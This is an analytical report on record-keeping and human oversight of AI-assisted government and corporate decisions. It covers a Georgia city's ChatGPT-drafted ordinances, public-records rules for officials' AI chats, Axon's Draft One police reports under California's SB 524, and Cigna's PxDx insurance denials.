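*Effingham agency pays tens of thousands to plug OpenAI project* (Lee, 2026) describes a similar gap in a chatbot record from another Georgia county. The chatbot could not complete a task because it was not logged in to Facebook, so it gave directions for connecting the account. Lee found nothing in the record to show whether anyone followed them.

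### Human review and three-minute sessions

Spell told Hsieh that a human reviews every ordinance, according to the AI Governance Institute. He added that if ChatGPT's text meets his needs without editing, the city will use it as written. Some of the text went on the council's agenda after sessions as short as three minutes. One prompt produced a policy under Title VI, a US civil-rights law against discrimination in federally funded programmes. The council passed it four days later with only the contact details changed. ChatGPT took about 15 seconds to generate another policy, on the treatment of pregnant workers.

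The 15 seconds measure how fast ChatGPT writes, not how carefully anyone read the result. The three-minute session is more informative, because Spell cannot have redrafted much in that time. But he could have printed the text and read it that evening, or sent it to a colleague. The draft could be reviewed at any time before the vote, which came four days later for the Title VI policy and 76 days later for the data-centre ordinance.

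The AI Governance Institute treats the short sessions and unchanged texts as an example of oversight failing, but the session times don't establish that. A careful reader who finds nothing wrong leaves a text unchanged, and so does someone who never reads it. Spell's reply fits both cases, so it is hard to disprove from the transcript.

The errors are stronger evidence. Anyone who reviewed the data-centre ordinance before March missed its reference to a zoning district that the city reportedly lacks, as well as the problems that staff found in May. Downing adds that the city's water superintendent did not recognise one of the water fees ChatGPT had written and called another a mistake. The superintendent would presumably have caught both in a review. The errors suggest that the people with the relevant knowledge did not check the texts, though they don't prove that nobody read them.

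Spell could support his account with marked-up copies, tracked changes or emails to the city's lawyers. The AI Governance Institute recommends that a reviewer record at least one edit, comment or sign-off before anyone approves an AI draft. This would help a little, but some officials would make a token edit to satisfy the rule.

Prompts can reveal more than session times. After residents complained about the missing hearing, Spell asked ChatGPT to help with a reply: "Reword this without sound like we broke the law." A reader could take this as an admission that the city had broken the law and that Spell wanted to hide it. Spell may also have thought the mistake was innocent and worried that his draft made it sound worse. Either way, the prompt shows what he wanted from the rewrite, which the finished email would not show.

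### Access to officials' chats

Other governments have released chat logs too. In *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, 2026), the media lawyer Steve Zansberg writes that two broadcasters found city staff in Washington State had used ChatGPT for letters, grant applications, policy documents and replies to the public. Half of a letter from the mayor of Bellingham seeking state funds for a Native American tribe matched ChatGPT's text word for word. Texas's transport department has also released its staff's conversations with ChatGPT.

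Governments have given several reasons for withholding AI chats. The federal Department of Housing and Urban Development withheld prompts and responses that staff had used in making policy, citing the deliberative process privilege, which protects officials' internal discussions before a decision. Colorado Springs made a similar argument for its mayor's chats and added that they were work product prepared for elected officials. In Pennsylvania, the governor's office argued that chats were exempt as notes. After a February 2026 ruling by the state's open-records agency, many employees' chats will probably stay private, according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026).

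As of September 2026, no court had published a decision on how these laws apply to officials' chats with AI. Zansberg thinks existing principles strongly favour disclosure when a chat concerns official work. He expects future disputes to be about poor retention, high costs and claims of privilege, according to the summary reprinted in Reason's *Are the Government’s Conversations with AI Accessible Under Public Records Laws* (2026). Poor retention is the worst of these for a reviewer, because a court can overrule a claim of privilege but cannot order an agency to release a chat that no longer exists.

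States have begun to tell their agencies which AI records to keep. Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) treats these interactions as public records if the input and output relate to public business. An official can check this by reading the chat. North Carolina agencies must disclose prompts and outputs on request unless an exception applies, according to UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*.

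### The National Archives memorandum

Federal agencies have a narrower test. The National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, set it out in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memorandum dated 21 August 2026. Under that guidance, an agency does not create a federal record merely by using an AI platform.

Under the Federal Records Act, a record is information that an agency made or received under federal law or in the course of public business. The information must also be "preserved or appropriate for preservation", either as evidence of what the agency did or because the data are useful. For AI material, the National Archives tells agencies to consider factors such as whether staff used it in official business, relied on it in making a decision, shared it with others or put it into the agency's own systems. Agencies should also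 consider whether they control the material and whether they have a legal or business need to keep it.

A prompt is therefore probably a record if the agency has saved it in its own system and staff have circulated it or used it officially. The spreadsheets in the NEH case would probably qualify, but the results of a query nobody acts on probably would not.

The memorandum considers an employee who switches on a feature that saves her AI queries and the results so that she can refresh her memory. This audit trail is probably a personal file, like rough notes, if she shares it with nobody and makes no decision from it. An agency might also log everything its staff do on an AI platform. Keeping that log does not make it a record, but entries that still exist months later become records if, for example, the agency captures them to investigate an employee for misuse.

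Chats held only by the AI company are another difficult case. An agency has not necessarily "received" information that sits on a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude, but it has if someone downloads the information or otherwise captures it in an agency system and staff use it for official purposes. Where a chat is stored also affects whether anyone can find it. In EPIC's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* (2024), the lawyer Enid Zhou asked whether agencies could search records in a company's storage when somebody requested them.

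Even material that does qualify may not last. The National Archives describes two kinds of AI record with short lives:

- A transitory record is one that the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for legal or financial obligations. The agency can destroy it as soon as it is no longer needed.
- An intermediary record is one that staff use to create a later record. The agency can destroy it once the later record exists.

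An AI-written first draft could easily be an intermediary record. The Federal Records Act does not bind Kingsland, but if a federal official wrote a regulation the way Spell wrote his ordinance, the chat would be on OpenAI's servers, and the agency might decide that it had never received the chat. If the official saved ChatGPT's draft in the agency's system, the agency could delete it after finishing the regulation. A reviewer would then have only the DeKalb text and the final version, and could not tell which changes came from ChatGPT and which from the official.

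### Judging reliance in advance

The reliance factor makes the test partly circular, because an agency must judge whether anyone relied on a chat before deciding whether to keep it, and the chat may be the best evidence of that reliance. The agency often has to make this judgement before anybody has challenged the underlying decision, and the people making it may be the ones whose conduct a reviewer would later question. Nobody can correct a mistaken deletion, while keeping a chat unnecessarily only wastes some storage.

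In one example from the National Archives, an employee researching a white paper asks an AI platform some questions with her audit trail switched on. She then changes the focus of her assignment, never shares the answers and does not use them in her research. The National Archives concludes that these materials are probably not records.

She may have changed the focus because her manager gave her a new instruction, or because the AI's answers convinced her the original topic was a dead end. In the second case, the AI influenced the paper more than if it had drafted a few paragraphs. On the facts given, her agency could delete the chat in either case.

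The National Archives requires agencies' policies to document how officials form important decisions, allow proper scrutiny by Congress and protect the rights of people whom the government affects. Material that no policy covers can still be a record if the agency needs it for legal or business reasons. An agency that took these duties seriously would keep the chats behind a major decision, but a less careful one could write up its reasons afterwards, perhaps without mentioning the AI.

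In *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, an article for the law and policy site Just Security, Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) criticise the result, arguing that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions in effect insulate their decisions from oversight. Marcum (2026) wrote in a social-media post about the memorandum that the public did not seem to have had a chance to comment on it.

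The criticism is persuasive where reliance is in doubt, because that is when a reviewer most needs the chat. Some state guidance has the same weakness. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* tells agencies that the more they rely on AI to make decisions, the more important it is to keep prompts and source data. This is sensible advice for a system that everyone knows is making decisions, but it is less useful when an official does not notice, or will not admit, how much a chatbot swayed her. Washington's test avoids the problem because it depends on what the chat is about.

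### The case for keeping less

The most obvious of the serious arguments for limits is the volume of records. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reports that more than 3.4 million people across the government were using AI in May 2026. Spell averaged about 56 sessions a month, and at that rate these users would create around 190 million. Most probably use AI less than he does, but even a tenth of that would be far too many to read. Text is cheap to store, so the greater cost would come from searching it and removing confidential material before release.

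Chats can also be more private than most office documents. An employee might ask a chatbot how to word a request for sick leave, or paste in a claimant's medical file. Keeping all of these chats for years would expose both the employee and the claimant if the archive leaked.

Officials also need to be able to ask naive questions and try out bad ideas, and they may stop if they expect to read their prompts in a newspaper. The National Archives' comparison with rough notes reflects this concern, as do the claims of privilege in Colorado and Washington, D.C. But the comparison is imperfect because a chat contains a commercial product's suggestions as well as the official's own thoughts, and the public has a reason to know which suggestions ended up in a policy.

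Privacy and candour are mainly reasons to restrict who can see a chat. An agency can keep a document but withhold it under an exemption, and a judge can then check whether the exemption applies. The volume of chats is a better reason to delete them, but the agency does not have to decide on the day of a chat whether anyone relied on it. It could keep every chat until the deadline for challenging a decision had passed, then sort them. Chats about work with no clear deadline, such as a white paper, would need a fixed retention period instead.

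Employees who know that the agency keeps every chat on its own system may use a different one, and this drawback of stricter retention is harder to avoid.

### Accounts outside the official log

Hsieh could read Spell's ChatGPT sessions because Spell chose to export them from his free OpenAI account. They did not come from an official log, and Kingsland had no documented policy on AI. If Spell had deleted his chats or left his job, the city might have had no copy. An auditor who looked only at the city's own systems could have found the finished ordinances but no sign of ChatGPT.

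It is unclear how common this is. Hsieh cites a Gallup survey in which more than 40% of US public-sector employees said they used AI tools for work in 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2024. That figure combines tools employers provide and log with private accounts employers cannot see, so it is not an estimate of unlogged use. Surveys on this subject also depend on people admitting to something their employer may forbid.

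In training slides from August 2026, the D.C. Office of Open Government (2026) advises that if employees discuss government business in messages, "the platform may not matter". The same reasoning would cover a private chatbot account on a personal phone. The practical problem is harder to solve, because an agency cannot hand over a chat it does not know about and has to rely on the employee to mention it.

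The City of San José's *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* are meant to prevent this. Staff must create a separate account for city work, which keeps public records apart from personal ones, and fill in a form whenever they use generative AI. When staff comply, the city has a list of uses and knows which accounts to search, but an employee who wants to hide a chat will not fill in the form.

Sometimes the finished text reveals that a chatbot was used. Wilkins reports that Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida congresswoman, was caught using the chatbot Claude on language for a defence bill after she accidentally pasted its advice into the public record. Determining how much of the proposal was hers would require the rest of the chat.

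## Police reports drafted by AI: comparing the first draft with the final text

Steven Hsieh could compare ChatGPT's drafts with Kingsland's laws only because Lee Spell chose to share the drafts. California police must now keep the AI's first draft whenever an officer uses AI to write a report.

A police report is often the only official account of an incident. It can affect whether a judge finds probable cause, whether a suspect stays in jail before trial and what plea bargain the two sides reach, as Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes tools that draft reports from facts officers type in, from their answers to spoken questions or, like Axon's Draft One, from body-camera recordings.

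### How Draft One writes a report

When an officer stops recording, Axon's software uploads the audio and transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer then goes through these steps:

1. Choose one or more recordings.
2. Enter the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and pick a length between about 200 and 800 words.
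3. Answer questions that the AI has generated from the transcript, and add any other details by typing or speaking.
4. Read the draft, then insert it into the report or discard it.
5. Edit the text, fill any gaps marked "[INSERT]" and type a name under an acknowledgement.

Draft One uses the words people spoke but not the video. Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see and to repeat what people tell them. If a department files reports with Axon's software, Draft One also uses whatever the officer has already entered in the report's other fields.

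In the standard acknowledgement, the officer declares that they reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits, believe it accurately represents "my recollection of the reported events" and would testify to its accuracy.

### The log in July 2025

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, published an investigation of Axon's Draft One in July 2025, based on public records and the company's manuals. The log for any given report showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but it did not contain the draft. If the officer pasted the text into another company's records system, the draft disappeared when the browser window closed. An officer could also generate several drafts from one recording, leaving no sign of how they differed.

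Even finding the AI-assisted reports was difficult. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they could not list the reports officers had written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because each ended with a disclosure that staff could search for.

Axon had chosen not to store drafts. In a recorded discussion, its senior product manager for generative AI explained that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Prosecutors must give certain evidence to the defence, which might include a stored draft. Another Axon manager argued that nobody expects officers who use a word processor to save every version.

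EFF answered that a Draft One report, unlike a word-processor draft, has two authors. This is a good reply, because the comparison that matters in court is between the software's text and the officer's changes. Axon's position also has some merit, since every stored draft is another copy of what victims and witnesses said.

### California's SB 524

California's governor signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. Its text is now section 13663 of the California Penal Code, which has three main requirements:

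- **Disclosure and signature.** A report that AI wrote wholly or partly must say so and name each program. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
- **First draft.** The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- **Audit trail.** For the same period, the department must keep a record of who used the AI and which video or audio footage went into the report, if any.

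Lawmakers narrowed the audit trail requirement before passing *SB 524*, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The trail does not have to include the officer's notes, the time spent on the draft or any history of edits, so the first draft is the more useful record. When the governor signed the bill, EFF wrote that judges and defence lawyers would readily see which parts of a report came from the officer and which from the computer.

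The law also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. This should make it harder for a defence lawyer to present a sentence the officer deleted as something the officer claimed. The rule is sensible, since the officer may have deleted the sentence because it was false.

Its definition of AI covers systems that draft reports from camera recordings or from an officer's dictation. A tool that expands typed notes seems to fall outside this definition, and an ordinary chatbot might too. Police1, a news site for police officers, warns that officers are already experimenting with AI writing tools, whether or not their departments have a policy.

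Disclosing AI use without providing the first draft has limited value, because a judge learns that AI was involved but not which sentences it wrote. In November 2026, a judge in Maricopa County, Arizona, released a man suspected of driving under the influence after the arresting officer's report disclosed the use of AI. According to *Maricopa County court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* (Hatchett, 2026), the judge said the AI-generated report made it impossible to determine probable cause. ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) notes that he did not rule out the case returning to court. With the first draft and the recording, a judge could at least check where the key statements came from.

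### What Axon changed

Departments could not comply with SB 524 using the version of Draft One that EFF examined. Axon planned to release a feature for retaining drafts in December 2025, and its May 2026 guide describes the settings. Retention is off by default because, Axon says, departments should update their policies before the system starts storing drafts.

If a department turns on the option, Axon keeps the AI's first draft as it stood before the officer inserted it into the report. It does not keep the edited versions. A reviewer can compare the first draft with the final report, but cannot tell from those two texts whether the officer or a supervisor made a particular change.

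Axon also does not store what the officer typed or narrated in step 3, and the log shows only whether the officer supplied such details. The retained "AI-generated" draft may therefore contain the officer's own account, reworded by the software, with nothing to mark where it begins and ends. This makes it harder than EFF hoped for a reader to separate the officer's writing from the computer's.

Administrators can now run a report on the use of Axon's Draft One across the whole department. By default, the tool refuses to write about felonies or arrests, and the log records the incident details entered for each request. If an officer enters "felony", is refused, and resubmits with "misdemeanor", an auditor can see both attempts. The auditor would still need to ask the officer whether the change was meant to evade the rule or correct a mistake.

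A missing signature is harder to interpret. Officers working in Axon's evidence system can copy up to half of a draft, in small pieces, before they have to sign. A request with no signature could therefore mean that the officer threw the draft away or that up to half of it is in the report.

Departments can also choose to have a draft deleted automatically once they have deleted all the recordings behind it. Axon advises against this setting for California departments that keep reports longer than recordings, because using it would break the law. Keeping the draft indefinitely solves the legal problem but may leave a reviewer with no recording to check the draft against. Section 13663 requires departments to identify the footage but does not itself require them to keep it.

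### Moving 40 words

Departments can require officers to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words in a draft before submitting it. A department can block reports that fall short or just warn the officer. Axon counts removed words, moved words and new text that replaces an "[INSERT]" gap as changes.

Suppose Officer Dunn's department requires officers to change at least 10% of the words in an AI draft. If she receives a 400-word draft about a traffic stop, she must change at least 40 words.

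| What Dunn does | Words that count | Meets the 10% rule? | Does the report give different facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves a 40-word paragraph about the weather to the end | 40 | Yes | No |
| Deletes 40 words in which the driver denies drinking | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Fills the gaps with 40 words about what she saw | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Changes "reached into his waistband" to "reached toward his waistband" | 1 | No | Yes |
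| Checks every sentence against the recording and finds no mistakes | 0 | No | No |

In the first row, Dunn passes without correcting or adding any facts. In the last row, the system stops her even though she has done exactly what the department wants, and she would have to alter 40 correct words to pass. A 40% threshold would make this worse, because she would have to change 160 words and might introduce errors.

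The waistband example comes from a SmarterArticles blog post, *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), which points out that the choice of preposition could help to justify a search or a shooting. The edit may be the most important in the table, but it changes only 0.25% of the draft.

Departments can also have Draft One insert absurd sentences, such as Axon's example about a spy ring of trained squirrels, which officers must remove before they submit the report. Removing such a sentence is better evidence that an officer read the draft than moving a paragraph is, but an officer who only skims would notice the squirrels and could still miss a small word such as "into".

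### Why editing does not measure influence

The edit share is the percentage of the AI's draft that the officer changed. It does not show how much the draft influenced Dunn's report, because it is measured from the AI's text rather than from the report she would have written on her own. The weight of advice, by contrast, is measured from the person's own first estimate. An edit share of 10% therefore does not show that the AI determined the other 90% of the report, though a lawyer might argue that it does.

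Much of the unchanged text may be what the officer would have written anyway. If the draft opens with the time she stopped the car and the driver's name, any competent report would include both. She may also have supplied some of the text herself, by speaking to the camera, filling in the form or answering the AI's questions. If the draft says the driver smelled of alcohol because she said so at the roadside, the influence ran mainly from her to the draft.

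The AI can also influence Dunn's account in the same step. It might ask about the driver's clothing, which she would not otherwise have mentioned, and her answer would then appear in the draft as a detail she supplied.

An AI draft can also add facts that an officer leaves in because they are correct. In 2024, Fortune reported on an Oklahoma City sergeant whose draft included the colour of a getaway car. The microphone had picked it up from another officer, but the sergeant did not remember hearing it. Such a sentence changes the report even though the officer never edits it. It is also hard to reconcile with an acknowledgement that the report reflects the officer's recollection.

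Omissions are harder to find because the missing detail is in neither text. Police1 gives the example of an AI-polished report that described a suspect's "nervous behavior" but left out his shaking hands and glances toward the car's centre console. If Dunn saw something similar and never said it aloud, Draft One could not have included it. She might have thought of it while writing from a blank page, but not while correcting a fluent account that seemed complete. A comparison of the two texts would show no edit. The video might show the detail, but not whether she would have mentioned it without the AI draft.

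### How a draft can change a memory

Experiments suggest that Dunn's memory, which has stayed the same in the example so far, may change while she edits. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details impaired their memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

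An officer who comes to remember a false detail in this way has no reason to correct it, so she leaves the sentence alone and truthfully signs that it matches her recollection. A reviewer who questions her months later would hear the same mistake and might wrongly treat the report and her testimony as independent sources.

The researchers tested two safeguards: asking people to look for errors and showing them body-camera footage. Both were largely effective, although *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), a conference abstract by the same team, describes the protection as partial. Departments that want officers to watch the footage should check their settings, because people assigned a newly created role in Axon's system can't view recordings by default but can still generate drafts from the transcripts.

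The participants in this experiment had read about the incident. Officers who were there may have stronger memories of it, so the effect on them could be smaller. Text written without AI can also mislead. Discover describes an earlier study in which a falsified police report misled volunteers even though the body-camera footage did not support the report.

Conversation with an AI may distort memory more than reading does. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article, then assigned them to read an honest or misleading summary, talk with an honest or misleading chatbot, or do nothing further. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them more. The researchers designed that chatbot to slip in falsehoods, which Draft One is not designed to do. Still, the result is a reason to study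 both the draft and the questions Draft One asks before writing it.

In a smaller study, *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed 28 people a silent 36-second video of an apparent robbery and asked them to write witness statements with GPT-4. Some participants submitted the chatbot's text unchanged, others edited it, and some wrote every word themselves while reading its suggestions. In the last case, a comparison of the texts could have found no copying even where a suggestion had changed the account.

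Participants noticed when the chatbot mentioned sounds, because the video had none. They were less sure about plausible details, such as the colour of someone's clothes, and tended to doubt their own memories rather than the chatbot. One participant suspected the chatbot had added details but "just didn't know how to correct it". If officers react the same way, they will correct a draft least where their memories are weakest, which is also where the draft is most likely to influence them.

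Zhou and colleagues had no group that wrote without AI, so they could not measure how much the chatbot changed anyone's memory. They also did not test participants before the writing task, because their pilot study had suggested that answering questions about the video could itself alter what people remembered. Asking a witness for a baseline judgement may therefore change the witness's memory.

### Comparing officers with and without the tool

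Researchers can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning officers to write with or without AI. The reports written without AI show, on average, what the other officers would have written without it. Adams and colleagues gave 80 reports from such a trial to 92 experienced police supervisors, who did not know which reports involved AI. Draft One had produced the first drafts of 20 of the reports, according to the ACLU, a civil-liberties group that opposes the technology.

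The AI-assisted reports were more complex and harder to read. Supervisors rated them as less accurate, enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. But they found no difference in overall quality, and they approved reports written with and without AI at the same rate, about 22%. A logged approval would therefore reveal little about whether AI had made a report worse.

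The supervisors judged how accurate the reports seemed, not whether they matched what happened. Results may also vary between tools. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), by the developers of a different system, compared 113 pairs of reports written with and without that system's help. Expert reviewers scored the assisted reports significantly higher on two measures, including terminology.

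A trial of this kind can estimate how much a tool changes reports in general, but a court can't use it to determine what Dunn would have written about one particular driver.

### What the first draft settles

The first draft is much better evidence of where a sentence came from. Suppose Dunn's final report says the driver admitted drinking, but the driver denies saying so. If the sentence is missing from the retained draft, somebody added it later. Dunn then cannot blame Draft One for inventing it, which answers one of EFF's main worries about officers who lie. If the draft said the driver denied drinking and the final report leaves this out, the defence can ask who removed it and why.

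If the admission was already in the draft, the next step is to check the recording. The driver may have said it, or the software may have transcribed the audio incorrectly. Background noise can also get into a report. According to SmarterArticles, an AI draft in Heber City, Utah, described an officer turning into a frog because the camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing nearby. A reviewer with the recording and the draft could trace that mistake without asking the officer.

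If nothing in the recording resembles an admission, the reviewer should check whether Dunn supplied extra details before generating the draft. If the log records that she did not, and she had entered nothing relevant elsewhere in the report, the software almost certainly made up the admission. If she did supply extra details, the reviewer cannot tell whether the software made up the admission or Dunn typed it, because Axon has not kept what she wrote. An officer who wanted to lie could enter a false statement as an extra detail and have it appear in the AI draft.

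Storing those notes would close this gap. They would also be Draft One's closest thing to a baseline judgement, since Dunn writes them before she sees the draft, although the AI's questions may already have influenced her. Axon encourages officers to treat the notes as "an informal memo for your eyes only", and some would write less freely if they expected a defence lawyer to read them. A department could instead ask for a short factual account before the officer opens Draft One. This would take up some of the time the tool is supposed to save, but it would show a reviewer which facts the officer recorded without the AI's help.

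## Insurance denials signed in seconds: review times and override rates

The log of an office that approves or refuses claims may show how long a reviewer spent on each case and how often the reviewer overrode the software. Such an office usually has no AI draft to compare with the final version, unlike a police department, which can count the words an officer changes. Critics have used review times and override rates to argue that people were rubber-stamping a computer's decisions. Review times are central to a lawsuit against Cigna, a large US health insurer, and override rates featured in the dispute over a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into categories.

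### How Cigna's PxDx system works

US insurers can refuse to pay for care they judge medically unnecessary, but many states require a company doctor to review the claim first. In March 2023, the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors were using a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to refuse claims in bulk without opening patients' files.

PxDx is a rule-matching tool, much simpler than a chatbot or a trained risk model. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures and the illnesses for which it will pay for them. If the diagnosis on a claim matches the list, the software can approve the claim automatically. Otherwise, it marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. According to former employees, the medical directors then signed these denials in batches.

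Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. One medical director denied 121,000 in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at that average. A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said that 50 claims took 10 seconds. That is 0.2 seconds each, so either the doctor was exaggerating or the 1.2-second average includes time spent on something besides clicking.

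Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, that the reviews happen after treatment and so do not deny anyone care, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It declined to give details. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviews "the PXDX stuff".

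### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and another group has brought a similar case in Connecticut. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the California case to continue. Under the patients' insurance plans, a medical director had to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had met this requirement because medical directors used the tool. Drozd wrote that an algorithm's decision does not meet the requirement merely because a medical director "pushes the button". He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

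At that stage of a case, a US judge must assume that the facts in the complaint are true. Drozd therefore ruled on what would follow if the doctors had averaged 1.2 seconds, without deciding whether they had. He also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. The remaining claims concern how Cigna made its decisions, and the patients could win on them without proving that a careful doctor would have approved any of the bills.

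Three of the six patients lost even those claims because a Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and that the company had no such letters for these three. The patients said that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence of this, and the judge accepted that PxDx had not handled their insurance claims. A missing record can be good evidence that nobody used a tool, but only if the tool always leaves one, and the court had to rely on Cigna's own statement that PxDx does.

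The case of Randall Rentsch, one of the remaining patients, could test this. His complaint describes a 2016 letter indicating that PxDx had reviewed his claim. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies sending him that letter. If Rentsch can produce it, Cigna's file of letters is incomplete, and the absence of a letter is weaker evidence than the court thought. If he can't, the complaint may have the details wrong.

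In the same answer, Cigna denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side summarised its case, Cigna says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says it will prove this, but does not give another number.

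A fourth patient left the case under the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, so only two remain. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed 12 days later, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the patients to ask to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027, so a ruling on how long the doctors spent reviewing claims may be some time away.

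### What a review time can prove

If the reported average is right, it limits how many claims the doctors can have examined. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. If a proper review takes five minutes, 100 hours is enough for 1,200 reviews, or 0.4% of the claims, even if the doctors spent no time on the others. Even if Cigna showed that the true average was ten times higher, the limit would be 4%. For half the claims to have had a five-minute review, the average would need to be at least two and a half minutes.

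A very short logged time rules out individual review only if the log covers all the time the person spent on the case. A log might record only the time between opening a batch and signing it, and a doctor could have studied the claims earlier in another program. Ames, the benefits officer who went through the bank statements before she saw the AI's recommendation, might accept that recommendation in two seconds. An auditor who timed only the last screen would wrongly conclude that she had approved it without checking.

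A short review time also doesn't show how much judgement a decision needed. Cigna argues that its doctors could work quickly because experts had already weighed the medical evidence when they wrote the coverage policies. This argument has some force when a claim breaks a clear rule, but less when the decision depends on the patient's history. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims PxDx sent them didn't include even the patient's race and gender.

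A long review time proves much less than a short one. If a log shows a file open for 20 minutes, the officer may have read it closely or left the desk. Even an officer who did read it may have been looking for reasons to agree with the software. If managers set a minimum review time, the logged times will probably get longer, but officers may not read any more than before.

A list of what the reviewer opened is often a better record than the duration of the review. If Cigna's systems logged every time a doctor opened a patient's file, a PxDx denial with no such entry would show that the doctor decided without opening the file, however long the claim was on the screen.

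### One agreement rate, two amounts of influence

Review times are evidence of how carefully people checked. Auditors measure how often people followed the software using the agreement rate or the override rate. The override rate is 100% minus the agreement rate when reviewers can only accept or reject.

Suppose an AI recommends a result in 1,000 cases and staff follow it in 970, an agreement rate of 97%. Assume that the AI can change a decision only by turning disagreement into agreement. In each of the 970 cases, staff either would have reached the same result without the AI or changed their decision because of it. The share of all decisions that the AI changed is therefore the agreement rate minus the rate at which staff would have reached the same result without it.

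| | Unaided agreement of 95% | Unaided agreement of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Would have agreed anyway | 950 | 600 |
| Changed to agree with the AI | 20 | 370 |
| Overrode the AI | 30 | 30 |
| **What the log shows** | **970 followed, 30 overridden** | **970 followed, 30 overridden** |

The AI changed 2% of decisions in one office and 37% in the other, but the logs are the same. Among decisions that followed the AI's recommendation, the chance that a decision would have been different without it (the probability of necessity) is 20 in 970, or about 2%, in the first office and 370 in 970, or about 38%, in the second.

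The assumption can fail because people sometimes react against advice. An officer who would have refused a claim might look at it again because the AI recommended refusal, and then approve it. If the AI moved 50 decisions towards its recommendations and 30 away from them, it would have changed 80 decisions, but the agreement rate would rise only from 95% to 97%. The subtraction gives the net effect, which is the smallest share of decisions the AI could have changed.

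The log contains only the first number in the subtraction. The second depends on baseline judgements, and an employer that has not recorded any needs a substitute for them.

### A baseline in Cigna's own papers

Cigna had a baseline for one test it added to the PxDx list, autonomic nervous system testing, which helps detect nerve damage. When Cigna was considering the addition in 2014, it was paying every claim for the test without review, according to a company presentation seen by ProPublica. In the presentation, Cigna estimated that listing the test would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it would previously have covered, and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal.

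So Cigna would have refused almost none of these claims without PxDx, which makes PxDx a but-for cause of nearly all the refusals that followed. Muney explained that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying small bills was cheaper than refusing them by hand. The 17,800 figure is a forecast rather than a count, but it is much stronger evidence of influence than the 1.2 seconds, and it came from a slide presentation that no audit trail would include.

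A patient may instead want to know what would have happened if a doctor had examined the claim properly. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a PxDx denial for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer then found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna would probably have paid at once without PxDx. If a Cigna doctor had reviewed the claim individually, the company might still have refused, as the second doctor did, although that doctor was considering a claim that a colleague had already denied.

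Appeals are a poor substitute for a baseline because so few people make them. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so 95% of denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded. When a congressional committee began looking into PxDx, its chair pointed to Cigna's separate Medicare Advantage plans for older and disabled people. Patients in those plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, ProPublica reported. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the success rate would probably have been lower for the other refusals. But a company that counted only reversals would report that about 84% of its refusals had held up, including all those that nobody appealed.

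### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

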